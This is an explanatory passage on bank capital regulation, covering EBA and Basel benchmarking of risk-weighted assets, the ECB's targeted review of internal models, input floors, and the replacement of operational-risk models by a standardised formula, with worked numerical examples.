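For some outlying banks, these differences could move the capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%. Suppose a bank has £10 million of capital and would have £100 million of RWA with typical estimates. With very low estimates, its RWA would be £83 million and its ratio 12%. With very high estimates, its RWA would be £125 million and its ratio 8%. So the strictest bank could report 50% more RWA than the most lenient for the same loans, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

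Banks' estimates were closest for companies and furthest apart for governments. The Committee thought the shortage of defaults might be one reason, especially for LGD. A bank that has never lost money on a government bond has almost no data for estimating how much it would lose in a default.

The study couldn't show whether the banks at 12% or those at 8% were more accurate. Supervisors need actual outcomes to judge that. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) compared estimates with outcomes for lending to individuals and small businesses at 35 banks. PDs matched default rates reasonably well on average across the banks, but much less well at individual banks. Local conditions explained part of the gap. The Committee also examined EAD estimates at 37 banks and found that some had no empirical support and some relied on data from an unrelated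 type of lending.

The Committee extended the method to derivatives, where a bank can lose money if the other party to a contract fails. Nineteen banks from ten jurisdictions took part in that test at the end of 2014, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BCBS publishes report on risk weighted assets for counterparty credit risk*.

### Europe's yearly comparison

Banks joined the 2013 trading exercise voluntarily, but in the EU, Article 78 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires banks with approved models to take part in a comparison every year. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts detailed banking standards, runs this yearly comparison and sends the results to each bank's supervisor.

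According to the EBA (2026), if a bank's figures differ significantly from those of most of its peers, or if banks' methods have so little in common that their results vary widely, the supervisor must find out why. If a bank's approach understates its capital requirement in a way that differences in risk can't explain, the supervisor must make the bank correct it.

#### Market risk

The EBA's latest exercise, reported in *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), included all 43 EU banking groups with approved market-risk models, from 13 countries. It covered 105 instruments, which the EBA combined into 168 portfolios. Banks entered the positions on 30 January 2025 and valued them a week later. Supervisors had to investigate any price outside the middle half of the banks' prices for that instrument. About half the prices always fall outside that range, however closely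 the banks agree, so this was only a first screen. After the risk calculations, the EBA gave supervisors a list of outliers and pointed out the banks that appeared on it most often.

Some of the apparent disagreement between models comes from banks misreading the instructions. Price dispersion for currency instruments fell from 19% in 2024 to 3% in 2025, mainly because the EBA clarified how to enter currency forwards.

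The EBA measures dispersion by ranking the banks' results and taking the values a quarter (Q1) and three-quarters (Q3) of the way up. Dispersion is (Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1), so a dispersion of 14% means Q3 is about a third higher than Q1.

| Measure, 2025 exercise | Average dispersion | Q3 as a multiple of Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| New standardised approach, main component | 8% | 1.2 |
| VaR | 14% | 1.3 |
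| Stressed VaR | 27% | 1.7 |
| Charge for defaults and downgrades | 43% | 2.5 |

Stressed VaR varies more than VaR partly because each bank chooses its own stress period. When the EBA looked only at banks with similar periods, their results were closer. The last row comes from models of rare events, for which banks have the least data. Results differ somewhat even under the standardised approach, because banks can misapply a fixed formula. The EBA (2026) reported continuing problems with currency translation and with assigning shares to industries, and flagged seven banks for further review.

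VaR dispersion has halved since 2021, when it was 27%. But the EBA linked that year's high figure to volatile markets during the pandemic, which magnified the differences between models, so part of the fall may reflect calmer market data. Supervisors could explain almost all of the deviations in the 2025 exercise.

The EBA collected no results from market-risk models in 2026, because it expected most banks to move to the standardised approach. In August the EBA said that banks choosing the EU's temporary relief multiplier would still have to take part using their old models, which they need to calculate the multiplier. It suspended data collection for the new FRTB models until it becomes clear how many banks will adopt them, and proposed moving the 2027 exercise to the second half of that year.

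#### Credit risk

The latest credit results use data from the end of 2024. Supervisors judged almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios, about 10% to 13% of estimates were too low without justification, while the share that was unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. One would expect more underestimates if banks want to save capital, but supervisors may also look harder for underestimates because the law requires them to correct them.

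Supervisors often learned little new from the comparison. When the EBA asked how they had used the results, in 49% of their answers they reported not using them to identify new underestimates. According to the EBA, this was because supervisors were in many cases already dealing with the problems through a long-running programme to repair credit models.

The EBA tracked the average corporate PD at 40 banks from 2015 to 2025. Leaving out the extremes, the gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The middle half of the banks stayed about as far apart as before, so the change came from banks with higher or lower averages. LGD showed no clear trend. In corporate lending, the ratio of loans to collateral accounted for only 15% of the variation in LGD, although differences in collateral should explain much of it.

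### How five banks can agree and all be wrong

Suppose five banks estimate the PD of the same group of companies, and all five use data from years without a recession. As in the earlier examples, the true long-run PD is 1%, which requires £7.39 of capital per £100. All the figures are invented.

| Bank | PD | Difference from median | Capital per £100 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46% | −8% | £5.36 | £2.03 |
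| B | 0.48% | −4% | £5.47 | £1.92 |
| C | 0.50% | 0% | £5.57 | £1.82 |
| D | 0.52% | +4% | £5.67 | £1.72 |
| E | 0.54% | +8% | £5.76 | £1.63 |

No bank is more than 8% from the median, so a supervisor comparing them would see nothing to investigate, even though every bank's capital requirement is 22% to 27% too low.

Now suppose a sixth bank has kept its records from the last recession and reports the correct PD of 1%, which makes it the only outlier. Its supervisor has no duty to push the estimate down, but its managers can see that competitors need about a quarter less capital for the same loans. They therefore have a reason to lower the estimate, and they can cite the comparison as a respectable argument for doing so.

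The spread can therefore narrow because banks have dropped bad methods or because they have copied one another. The EBA suggests that PD variation may have fallen because regulators tried to make estimation more uniform, which is plausible but doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate. The Basel Committee also considers some diversity desirable, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks model risk in the same way. If every model shows a jump in risk on the same day, every bank may try to sell the same assets.

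Banks can also prepare for the test. The EBA publishes the instruments in advance, and many of them return each year. A bank could correct its model for those instruments without fixing similar faults elsewhere. The EBA gives "knowledge of the portfolios" as one of the likely reasons for the long decline in variation, in a release carried by Hungary's central bank, MNB (2025). That may only mean that banks make fewer mistakes when entering familiar positions. Changing the instruments more often would make preparation harder, but some that the EBA introduced in 2023 produced widely dispersed results simply because they were new.

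Good results on test portfolios may also reveal little about a bank's real positions. In the 2013 exercise, ten banks modelled complex credit trades for which the rules set a minimum charge. The minimum exceeded the modelled figure in only four of 68 test cases, but four of the ten banks said it did for their actual holdings.

Supervisors need evidence from outside the peer group to find an error that all banks share. The EBA now compares PDs with average default rates over ten years, and at the end of 2024 the PDs were higher on average in every type of lending. This is more reassuring than the German results for 2008–2012, but default records can also be distorted at all banks at once. The EBA's *Results from the 2021 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2022) showed that default rates and PDs for small-business retail loans were significantly lower in 2020 than in 2019, despite the pandemic.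 Government support and payment holidays seem to have kept borrowers from defaulting, so any bank that treats 2020 as an ordinary recession year will underestimate how many borrowers default in a recession without such help.

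## Investigating models on site: the ECB's targeted review and what followed

Comparing banks can show that one bank's estimates are unusually low, but not which data or assumptions made them low. To find the cause, inspectors have to go into the bank and redo the calculations from the data behind the model. The ECB did this between 2017 and 2019 at 65 banks that were already using approved models to calculate their capital requirements.

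### Why the ECB started the review

The ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities in November 2014. It inherited the models those authorities had approved, along with their different readings of the same EU rules. For example, a few national supervisors had told banks which years to include in the long-run default rates behind their PDs. Most countries had no such guidance, and banks there generally used whatever data they had, which often began with Basel II.

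The ECB launched the Targeted Review of Internal Models at the beginning of 2016. According to the project's final report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), critics had complained since the financial crisis that banks' models were too complex to check and that their results differed for reasons unrelated to risk. The ECB wanted to confirm that the models complied with the law and gave comparable results. It also wanted supervisors in different countries to judge models in the same way.

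### How an investigation worked

There were too many credit models for the ECB to examine them all, so it chose those that covered the most lending and those that seemed to perform badly, for instance because the bank's own validators had criticised them or because they stood out in the EBA's yearly comparison. The selected models covered 66% of the credit exposures in the review's scope. For trading risk and for counterparty risk (the risk that the other party to a derivative fails), the ECB reviewed nearly every approved model.

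Before sending inspectors to banks, the ECB published a guide to its interpretation of the rules, and its specialists wrote a common set of tests and data requests. Inspectors in Madrid and Frankfurt could then ask for the same records and run the same checks.

A team usually had eight or nine members, led by an employee of the ECB or a national supervisor. More than a third of the inspectors were outside consultants. Consultancies may also work for the banks they help to inspect, so the ECB required them to keep their teams separate and barred them from related work for a period afterwards.

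The team recalculated the bank's estimates, read its documentation and interviewed its staff. In every credit investigation, it also checked the historical records of defaults and losses and the systems that stored them. These checks revealed weaknesses in how banks managed their data in 92% of the investigations of retail and small-business models.

A specialist from the ECB or another country's authority then reviewed the team's report, so that similar defects would lead to similar findings. The bank could dispute the facts. Specialists compared the finished reports across banks and sometimes added findings that a team had missed. Finally, the ECB issued a binding decision. It normally prepared these decisions in batches, to treat banks with the same defect alike.

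The average investigation took about 30 weeks, 14 of them on site. If every team member stayed for the whole on-site phase, the 200 investigations took about 24,000 person-weeks at the banks alone. Even before the review, the ECB had too few inspectors to deal with banks' requests to introduce or change models. The review worsened the shortage by creating more requests, because banks had to change their models to repair the defects.

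### What the inspectors found

The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings, which the ECB (2021) gave as "more than 5,000" in its press release. The ECB graded each finding from F1 to F4 by its actual or potential effect on the bank's finances, capital requirement, governance or risk control. About 30% were severe, meaning F3 or F4. A severe finding could concern a validation team that lacked independence, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the bank had too little capital.

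| Part of the model | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|
| PD, retail and small-business loans | 67% |
| LGD, retail and small-business loans | 95% |
| PD and LGD, low-default portfolios | 96% |
| VaR and stressed VaR methods | about 60% |
| Trading-book charge for defaults and downgrades | just over 80% |

These percentages are high partly because the investigations were so detailed. The average investigation produced more than 20 findings, so at least one was likely to be severe. The differences between the rows are more informative, because they show that banks had the most trouble where they had the fewest outcomes to learn from.

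For retail and small-business loans, most banks could calculate default rates adequately. More than 70% of investigations ended without a severe finding on yearly default rates or their long-run average. Loss given default (LGD) was much harder to calculate, because a bank has to trace recoveries over many years and allocate them to the right loans. Investigators found at least one problem in every investigation with how the bank calculated its past losses. About a third of banks could not link a restructured loan to the original one, which makes the final loss hard to determine.

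The low-default portfolios were mainly loans to larger companies, banks and specialised projects. In more than half of the LGD models for these loans, the bank had not based its estimate on actual losses at all. Many banks took default data from outside sources, and in 57% of those cases they had not properly checked whether the outside borrowers resembled their own. Banks had not recalibrated several PD models since the 2008–09 crisis.

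In market risk, 11 of the 19 models of defaults and downgrades assumed PDs below 0.01% for some borrowers, typically governments with very good ratings. Inspectors also found that banks defined the 99th percentile differently. With 250 days of data, the worst 1% is two and a half days, so a bank must decide whether VaR is the second-worst loss, the third-worst or something in between. If those losses are €12 million and €10 million, the choice changes VaR by up to a fifth. Compared with the ECB's simplified method, eight banks' definitions gave a lower capital requirement and eight gave a higher one.

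The even split suggests that an unclear rule caused the differences, since banks trying to save capital would have tended to choose the lower figure. The ECB accepts that some of the other findings also came from vague rules or from what national supervisors had previously told banks. About 7% of the findings on retail and small-business models did not concern a binding requirement, and some of these referred only to draft standards.

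### One defect from finding to repair

The ECB uses a hypothetical example to illustrate an error that its inspectors found several times. In the example, a bank's portfolio grows quickly while its default rate falls.

| Year | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 30 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1,500 | 40 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1,800 | 45 | 2.5% |
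| 6 | 2,100 | 50 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 2,400 | 55 | 2.3% |

The rules require the average of the seven yearly default rates, which is 3.1%. The bank instead divides all 280 defaults by the sum of the yearly borrower numbers, 10,300, and gets 2.7%. This gives more weight to the good years, when the bank had more customers, and makes the PD about 11.5% too low. The mistake is easy to make because the rules require an average across all defaults for LGD.

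An inspector with the standard data request can find the error by recalculating the average. The ECB then imposes an obligation, an order to repair the defect by a deadline. Most deadlines in the review were at least a year away, and the bank's capital requirement would be too low in the meantime. The ECB can therefore add a limitation, a binding restriction on the use of the model until the bank repairs it. A suitable limitation here would be to multiply every PD by 1.13.

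If the loans are to large companies, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the 2004 formula requires €10.00 of capital per €100 at the bank's PD and €10.34 at the correct one. The limitation raises the requirement to €10.34 immediately. The bank then recalculates its long-run average, tests the new PDs and, if the change is material, applies for approval. Once the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has met the obligation, the multiplier no longer applies. The bank still needs €10.34 because the corrected model itself now produces the higher PD.

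Only some findings led to an order to change the model. When a bank had made a defensible choice but hadn't explained it, the ECB asked for analysis or better documentation. A bank that had made a doubtful choice could either justify it or change it.

### What the review did to capital requirements

By April 2021 the ECB had issued or was preparing 253 decisions, and 74% of them contained at least one limitation. The ECB estimated that the limitations and the model changes it approved during the review would raise RWA for the reviewed models by 12%, from €2,248 billion to €2,523 billion. More than 90% of the €275 billion increase came from credit risk.

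CET1 ratios fell by an average of 71 basis points (0.71 percentage points), and by 51 basis points at the median bank. For a bank with a 15% ratio, a 0.71-point fall is equivalent to a rise of about 5% in total RWA.

Most corrections were modest. Almost 65% of the multipliers on PD were between 1.1 and 1.2, and more than 60% of those on LGD were between 1.05 and 1.1. But around a tenth of the PD multipliers were above 1.5.

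The ECB could not always calculate a multiplier. In 36% of the decisions on low-default portfolios, it set a floor at the level of the foundation approach, usually because the bank lacked the data to show how large its error was. Under such a floor, a bank that had estimated an LGD of 30% for unsecured loans would have to use 45%, which would raise its capital requirement for those loans by half.

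For trading models, the ECB replaced differing national practices with one method for setting the multiplier, based on the number and severity of unresolved findings. On average it added 0.63 to the basic VaR multiplier of three. For a bank with a ten-day VaR of €30 million, that is about €19 million of extra capital. But eight of the 30 banks that received this second decision had their VaR multiplier lowered.

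The 12% covers only part of the review's effect. It leaves out the effect of banks carrying out their obligations, because the ECB could not predict how each bank would repair its model. It also leaves out the steps banks took before the inspectors arrived. Some improved their models, while others withdrew requests for changes or asked to return to a simpler approach.

### Did the results become more comparable?

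The ECB says the review reduced unwarranted variability, meaning differences in risk weights not explained by differences in risk. Its quantitative evidence is limited. The ECB took the average LGDs that banks had reported for large companies and financial institutions, applied the review's limitations and compared the spread before and after. The spread narrowed considerably, especially for unsecured loans.

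Some of that narrowing was automatic. Where a limitation imposed a floor, the ECB assumed an average LGD of 45% for unsecured loans. If three banks have estimates of 25%, 35% and 45% and the supervisor sets a floor of 45%, the spread disappears, but none of the banks knows any more about its likely losses. The calculation also simulated temporary measures, so it can't show how far apart the repaired models' estimates would be.

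The ECB's other evidence is a set of examples, which are more persuasive about how the mechanism works than about how large its effect is. In one example, two banks have the same recoveries after a default, but one discounts them at 5.5% a year and the other at 2%. The ECB calculates an LGD of 69.5% for the first bank and 66.7% for the second. A common discount rate removes that difference.

Later data are less encouraging. The EBA's yearly comparison shows no clear convergence in most banks' corporate PDs and LGDs up to 2025. However, its figures don't fully control for differences between banks' customers, so they are not a direct test of the review.

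### Usable models, or years of understated risk?

The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models as long as they fixed the defects. A harsher reading is that supervisors had let banks understate their risks for years. The ECB came close to saying so when it attributed the fall in capital ratios to the discovery that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated".

Both readings can be true, because a model could stay in use without saving the bank much capital. In a few cases the ECB doubted the PD and LGD estimates so much that it set a floor at the level of the standardised approach. The model stayed approved but could no longer reduce the bank's capital requirement below that level. The ECB considered this milder than revoking permission, because the bank could still choose to repair the model or give it up.

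The 12% is not a reliable measure of how much banks had understated their risk. Some limitations covered uncertainty that nobody could quantify. The ECB also deliberately picked some models that seemed weak. In 81 of the 200 investigations, it was also assessing a requested model change, so some defects may have been in new versions that had not yet affected the bank's capital.

The corrections also mostly went in one direction. The ECB used limitations to compensate for estimates that may be too low, but had no equivalent measure for estimates that were too high. Suppose half the models understate RWA by 10% and the other half overstate them by 10%. If the supervisor corrects only the first half, total RWA rise even though the models were right on average.

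Even so, the harsher reading fits much of the evidence. Mistakes such as using the wrong average predictably lower PDs when a bank is growing in good times, and a model that nobody has recalibrated since 2009 has probably had the same faults for a long time. National supervisors had approved these models and the banks were supposed to validate them every year, but neither check had removed the errors. The review did not investigate whether banks made the errors to save capital.

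### Faster approval since October 2026

After the review, requests from banks still largely determined which models the ECB inspected. It carried out 74 on-site investigations of models in 2025, and more than 90% of them followed a request to approve a new model or a material change to an existing one (ECB, 2026).

The approval procedure could also delay a bank's capital savings and force it to run its old and new models side by side for long periods, Koranyi reported for Reuters. A delay could make the bank less safe if the new model would have corrected an error and raised its capital requirement.

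Since 1 October 2026, a bank has been able to introduce a material change to a credit model shortly after submitting a complete application. One of its internal control functions, such as internal audit or the validation unit, must first credibly confirm that the model complies with the rules and that the bank is ready to use it. The ECB no longer automatically sends inspectors. It intends to spend the time this saves on models that produce unusual results or may perform badly as the economy changes. It can still make a bank wait for an investigation in cases it considers sensitive.

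Until the ECB has checked a model on site, a temporary floor prevents the bank's risk weights from falling below 98% of their current level. If the bank is extending the model to new portfolios or subsidiaries, the risk weights cannot fall at all.

A bank with €10 billion of loans at an average risk weight of 70% needs €560 million of capital to meet a ratio of 8%. A new model gives a risk weight of 60%, which would reduce the requirement to €480 million, but the floor keeps the risk weight at 68.6% and the requirement at €549 million. The bank gets €11 million of the reduction immediately and the other €69 million only if the ECB investigates the model and lifts the floor.

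This removes most of the benefit of a model that understates risk, but it doesn't stop a bank from correcting a defect too little. Suppose properly correcting a defect in the current model would raise the risk weight from 70% to 80%. If the bank's new version raises it to only 72%, the floor has no effect, and the bank has €64 million less capital than it should. This case matters because many model changes correct defects found earlier. Repeated changes could also weaken the floor, because the ECB's announcement did not specify whether a second change before an investigation would get a new 98% floor. If it did, five changes could lower risk weights by almost 10%.

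Much therefore depends on the bank's internal control staff. In 2021 the ECB reported that banks often lacked adequate validation tests, that some validation units were not properly independent and that some audit departments lacked skilled staff. The ECB now says that its review and the EBA's programme to repair credit models have substantially improved validation and audit. That is plausible after several years of work, but the people who confirm the model still work for the bank that benefits from a lower capital requirement.

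The consultancy KPMG, which advises banks on the procedure, expects the confirmation to require a thorough review backed by evidence. It warns banks that a later investigation could bring new findings and even force them to reverse a change. That threat gives control staff a reason to be careful, provided the ECB inspects often enough for banks to take it seriously. KPMG also notes that the ECB has not clearly defined what counts as a sensitive case, which leaves each bank's supervisors some discretion.

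The ECB will also have fewer changes to approve. On the day of the ECB's announcement, the EBA published a draft standard that relies more on numerical thresholds to decide which changes are material. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach*, fundamental changes such as a complete redesign would count as material whatever their effect on capital. The standard cannot take effect until the European Commission endorses it.

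Many other changes would require only a notification. iason's *The EBA Streamlines Supervisory Approvals for IRB Model Changes* lists refinements of method, data updates and adjustments to validation frameworks among them. A bank could therefore loosen the tests its validators apply without needing approval, and then, under the ECB's new procedure, rely on those validators to vouch for a new model. Supervisors would still receive the notification, but they would have to recognise the change's importance and act on it.

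The ECB is also trying to reduce the number of models it supervises. It encourages banks to use the standardised approach for portfolios that are small, have little representative data or require models that are expensive to maintain. Finadium's *ECB updates internal models guide for revised Basel framework* describes how the ECB's revised guide helps banks decide which portfolios are suitable for modelling.

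## Restricting or withdrawing models where data are thin

While the ECB was preparing to inspect banks' models, the Basel Committee was considering whether banks should model some risks at all. Inspectors can make a bank correct a wrong average, but they can't supply the missing data when a type of loss has never happened.

### The Committee's test

The Basel Committee's *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (March 2016) proposed to end the IRB approach for exposures whose risk banks could not estimate "sufficiently reliably for regulatory capital purposes". Where banks could still use models, the Committee would set minimum values for their estimates and narrow the choice of estimation methods. It did not want overall capital requirements to rise significantly.

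Suppose a bank has lent to 400 large companies for five years and none has defaulted. If the true PD were 0.15%, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no defaults over those 2,000 company-years. At an LGD of 40%, the risk weight is 33% for a PD of 0.15% and 17% for a PD of 0.05%, and the bank can't rule out either PD from its own record. The record also contains no information about LGD, because the bank has never had to recover a defaulted loan.

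The Committee's choices also imply a second question, whether the bank knows more about the risk than the regulator. A bank that lends to thousands of local shops has payment records that nobody else has, but its file on a multinational consists largely of published accounts, credit ratings and bond prices. Beyhaghi and Weitzner found that banks' private information mainly concerned small and fast-growing companies, which fits this distinction. Where a bank knows little that others don't, its model does little to improve the capital calculation, but the bank can still use it to reduce its requirement.

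In its 2017 summary of the final reforms, the Basel Committee still expected internal models to measure risk more accurately than standardised approaches. It restricted their use because banks had an incentive to minimise their risk weights and because some assets, such as low-default portfolios, "cannot be modelled reliably or robustly".

### Large companies, banks and shares

The 2016 proposal would have stopped banks from modelling certain large companies and financial institutions, according to the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton's *Basel Committee Proposes Constraints on Use of Internal Model Approaches* (2016). Banks objected. The Clearing House, an association of large American banks, said in its *Comments in Response to Consultative Document* (2016) that the plan would remove a large share of credit exposures from the advanced approach. The IIF, an international association of financial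 firms, wanted the Committee to help banks overcome the shortage of data and to tighten modelling standards for company loans.

The final standard was a compromise in which the Basel Committee withdrew only the advanced version for financial firms and for companies in groups with annual revenue above €500 million, normally averaged over three years. A bank can still estimate these borrowers' probabilities of default, but must use the regulator's figure for loss given default.

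The Basel Committee set that LGD at 45% for ordinary unsecured loans to financial firms and 40% for those to other companies. Banks reduce it for collateral by a fixed rule, not by their own experience of selling collateral. If a company secures a €100 loan with a building worth €100, the bank first deducts 40% from the building's value, which leaves €60. It then applies an LGD of 20% to €60 of the loan and 40% to the other €40, which gives an overall LGD of 28%.

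The change raised capital requirements for some banks and lowered them for others. A bank that had estimated an LGD of 30% for unsecured loans to large companies now needs a third more capital for them. A bank that was already using the foundation version needs about 11% less, because Basel II had set the LGD for these loans at 45%.

Regulators no longer let banks use their own models for shares they hold as investments. Under Basel II, a bank could model the quarterly loss on its shares that it should exceed only once in 100 quarters, or 25 years, but ten years of data contain only 40 quarters. A bank could also treat a company's shares like a loan, with a PD and a fixed LGD of 90%, but shareholders can lose most of their money without a default. For listed shares, the bank also has little information that the market lacks. Most shares now carry a standardised risk weight of 250%, and speculative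 investments in unlisted companies carry 400%.

The Committee did not apply its test consistently. It had proposed to stop banks from modelling specialised lending, which covers loans that a single project, property or ship is meant to repay. The accounting firm PwC noted in *Basel IV constrains the use of IRB approach to credit risk* that the final standard kept both versions of the IRB approach for these loans. Yet in the same standard the Committee mentioned the loans' "data limitations" as a reason to let banks stay on a simpler method.

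Governments are a bigger exception. Banks may still use the advanced version for them, even though governments default even more rarely than large companies and the Committee's 2013 comparison found that banks disagreed most about them. Neither the reliability of the estimates nor any special knowledge banks have can explain why this is still allowed.

### Input floors

Where banks may still use their own estimates, input floors set a minimum for each estimate. If a bank's PD or LGD is below the floor, the bank uses the floor in the capital formula instead. The table shows the main floors in the Basel Committee's standard.

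| Type of loan | Minimum PD | Minimum LGD, unsecured | Minimum LGD, fully secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.05% | 25% | 0% to 15% |
| Home mortgages | 0.05% | – | 5% |
| Credit cards, balance carried over | 0.1% | 50% | – |
| Credit cards, always repaid in full | 0.05% | 50% | – |
| Other retail loans | 0.05% | 30% | 0% to 15% |

The range in the last column reflects the type of collateral, with a floor of 0% for financial assets such as cash, 10% for property or unpaid customer invoices and 15% for other physical goods. The EAD floor is the amount already lent plus half of what the standardised approach would add for undrawn credit. None of the floors applies to governments.

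Suppose a bank makes an unsecured 2.5-year loan to a company with revenue of €300 million. The bank estimates a PD of 0.03% and an LGD of 15%. The last row shows what would happen if the company's revenue were above €500 million.

| Estimates used | PD | LGD | Risk weight | Capital per €100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own | 0.03% | 15% | 4.8% | €0.39 |
| With the PD floor | 0.05% | 15% | 6.6% | €0.52 |
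| With both floors | 0.05% | 25% | 10.9% | €0.87 |
| Foundation version | 0.05% | 40% | 17.5% | €1.40 |

The two floors more than double the requirement for this loan, but they affect only extremely low estimates. If a bank reports a PD of 0.5% when the true PD is 1%, its estimate is far above the floor and it keeps its whole saving. Even the safest-looking quarter of approved loans in the German data had an average PD of 0.06%, so a floor of 0.05% would have closed very little of the gap between PDs and defaults.

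### How banks modelled operational risk

Operational risk is the risk of loss from fraud, human error, lawsuits, failed systems and outside events such as floods. Basel II introduced the first international capital requirement for it. Banks could use one of three simple methods based mainly on income. With their supervisor's permission, they could instead build their own models under the advanced measurement approach (AMA).

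Under the AMA, a bank had to estimate the annual loss it should exceed only once in 1,000 years. It needed five years of its own loss records, or three when it first adopted the approach. It also had to take into account losses at other banks, the quality of its own controls, and managers' judgments of how often disaster scenarios such as rogue trading might occur. The Committee let the bank choose its method.

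Banks commonly sorted past losses into groups, such as card fraud or legal claims. For each group, they fitted one statistical distribution to the number of losses in a year and another to the size of each loss. They then simulated a very large number of years, added the groups together and took the annual total that only one simulated year in 1,000 exceeded.

A bank's one-in-1,000-year loss is hard to estimate because the estimate depends almost entirely on the largest losses, of which a bank has very few. Suppose a bank suffers ten losses a year above €1 million, and the share of them that exceeds *x* million euros is *x*^(−*a*), a common assumption for losses of this kind. In 1,000 years the bank would have 10,000 such losses. The one-in-1,000-year loss is therefore roughly the amount that one loss in 10,000 exceeds, or 10,000^(1/*a*) million euros.

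| *a* | Share of losses above €10 million | Expected number in five years | One-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2.0% | 1.0 | €225 million |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 1.6 | €464 million |
| 1.3 | 5.0% | 2.5 | €1,194 million |

With 50 losses in its records, the bank can estimate *a* only with a standard error of about 0.2. Its capital requirement could therefore be several times higher if it had three losses above €10 million in those five years rather than one. A different distribution that fits the 50 losses equally well could change the requirement again.

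Where loss data are thin, banks use scenarios based on judgement. If one manager thinks a trader could lose €1 billion once in 200 years and another thinks once in 500, no records exist to show which estimate is right. A supervisor would have just as much trouble choosing between them.

After reviewing the results, the Basel Committee decided that the advanced measurement approach (AMA) had failed. In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), it concluded that the AMA's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices had made risk-weighted assets more variable and eroded confidence in capital ratios. The Committee proposed replacing the AMA and the three simpler methods with one formula, and adopted a revised version in December 2017.

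### The formula that replaced the models

The new requirement starts from the bank's accounts. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines a business indicator, which measures how much business a bank does, as the sum of three parts averaged over three years:

- Net interest income, up to a cap of 2.25% of interest-earning assets, plus dividends received.
- The larger of fee income and fee expenses, plus the larger of other operating income and other operating expenses.
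- The profit or loss on the trading book plus the profit or loss on the rest of the bank's financial assets and liabilities, with losses counted as positive amounts.

The bank multiplies the first €1 billion of the indicator by 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15% and anything above that by 18%. The result is the business indicator component (BIC). For all but the smallest banks, the standard then adjusts this amount using the bank's own loss record:

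Loss component (LC) = 15 × average annual operational losses over ten years

Multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

Capital = BIC × multiplier

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If the loss component equals the BIC, the multiplier is exactly 1.

For example, suppose a bank has €2.5 billion of net interest income, which is below the cap, and €0.1 billion of dividends, for a total of €2.6 billion. Its fee income of €1.6 billion exceeds its fee expenses, and its other operating expenses of €0.2 billion exceed its other operating income, so these two larger amounts add €1.8 billion. It made €0.4 billion on its trading book and lost €0.2 billion on its other financial assets, which adds €0.6 billion because losses count as positive amounts. The indicator is therefore €5 billion, and the BIC is €720 million (12% of the first €1 billion plus 15% of the other €4 billion).

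| Average annual losses | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | €390 million |
| €24 million | €360 million | 0.83 | €597 million |
| €48 million | €720 million | 1.00 | €720 million |
| €96 million | €1,440 million | 1.24 | €894 million |

Doubling the losses from €48 million to €96 million raises the requirement by only 24%, whereas in the AMA example a similar change in the bank's experience could triple it.

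The Committee lets each country set the multiplier to 1 for all its banks, in which case the bank in the example needs €720 million whatever its past losses. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association of firms that share data on operational losses, lists the EU, Britain and Australia among the jurisdictions that ignore past losses. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore count them, and India plans to. American regulators proposed a multiplier in 2023 but dropped it from their March 2026 proposal, according to Debevoise & Plimpton (2026).

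ORX also lists the PRA's reasons. Rare, very large losses differ so much from one another that they are poor predictors of the next one. The ten-year average gives a loss from nine years ago the same weight as one from last year, even if the bank has since left the business that caused it. If the bank in the example pays a single €480 million fine, its average annual loss rises from €48 million to €96 million and its requirement rises by €174 million. Ten years later the fine drops out of the average and the requirement falls back, even if nothing changed at the bank that year.

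The PRA also thought the multiplier rose too slowly for banks with very large past losses. It prefers to set extra requirements for such banks individually, which reintroduces supervisory judgement.

### When the model gives the higher figure

Withdrawing an unreliable model can lower the capital requirement, as it would in the United States by the agencies' estimates. The estimates, which Debevoise & Plimpton reproduce, cover nine of the largest bank holding companies. The banks' models put risk-weighted assets for operational risk at $1,745 billion, while the proposed formula gives $927 billion. At 8%, those figures correspond to about $140 billion and $74 billion of capital.

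Banks would not be free to pay out the difference. They currently calculate their capital ratio in two ways and must meet their requirements with the lower result. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the American standardised approach has no separate charge for operational risk because regulators treat that risk as already covered by the credit risk weights. Yet the standardised approach gives the higher total for the nine companies together, $7,673 billion against $7,362 billion under the advanced approaches, so for many of them the operational-risk model probably did not determine how much capital they needed.

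This may partly explain why the modelled figures are so high, since a bank gains little by lowering a figure that doesn't affect its requirement. The very large legal settlements that followed the financial crisis probably also stayed in the banks' data for years. Neither explanation shows that the models overstated the risk. The formula's lower result doesn't show this either, because the agencies chose its coefficients and left out past losses. But the figures show that unreliable models don't always produce low requirements. Replacing them to make capital ratios more comparable can leave banks with less capital for the same risk.

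### Credit valuation adjustment

A derivative can lose value even if the other party never defaults. Suppose a company is expected to owe a bank €100 million throughout a five-year contract, and the bank would lose 60% of that if the company defaulted. If the company's credit spread is 1%, the expected loss over five years is about €4.8 million, ignoring discounting. The bank deducts this amount, called the credit valuation adjustment (CVA), from the contract's value.

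If the spread widens to 3%, the deduction grows to about €13.3 million and the bank records a loss of €8.5 million, even though the company has paid everything on time. The Basel Committee estimated that about two-thirds of banks' losses from counterparty risk during the 2007–09 crisis were CVA losses and only a third came from actual defaults. Basel III therefore added a capital requirement for CVA losses in 2010.

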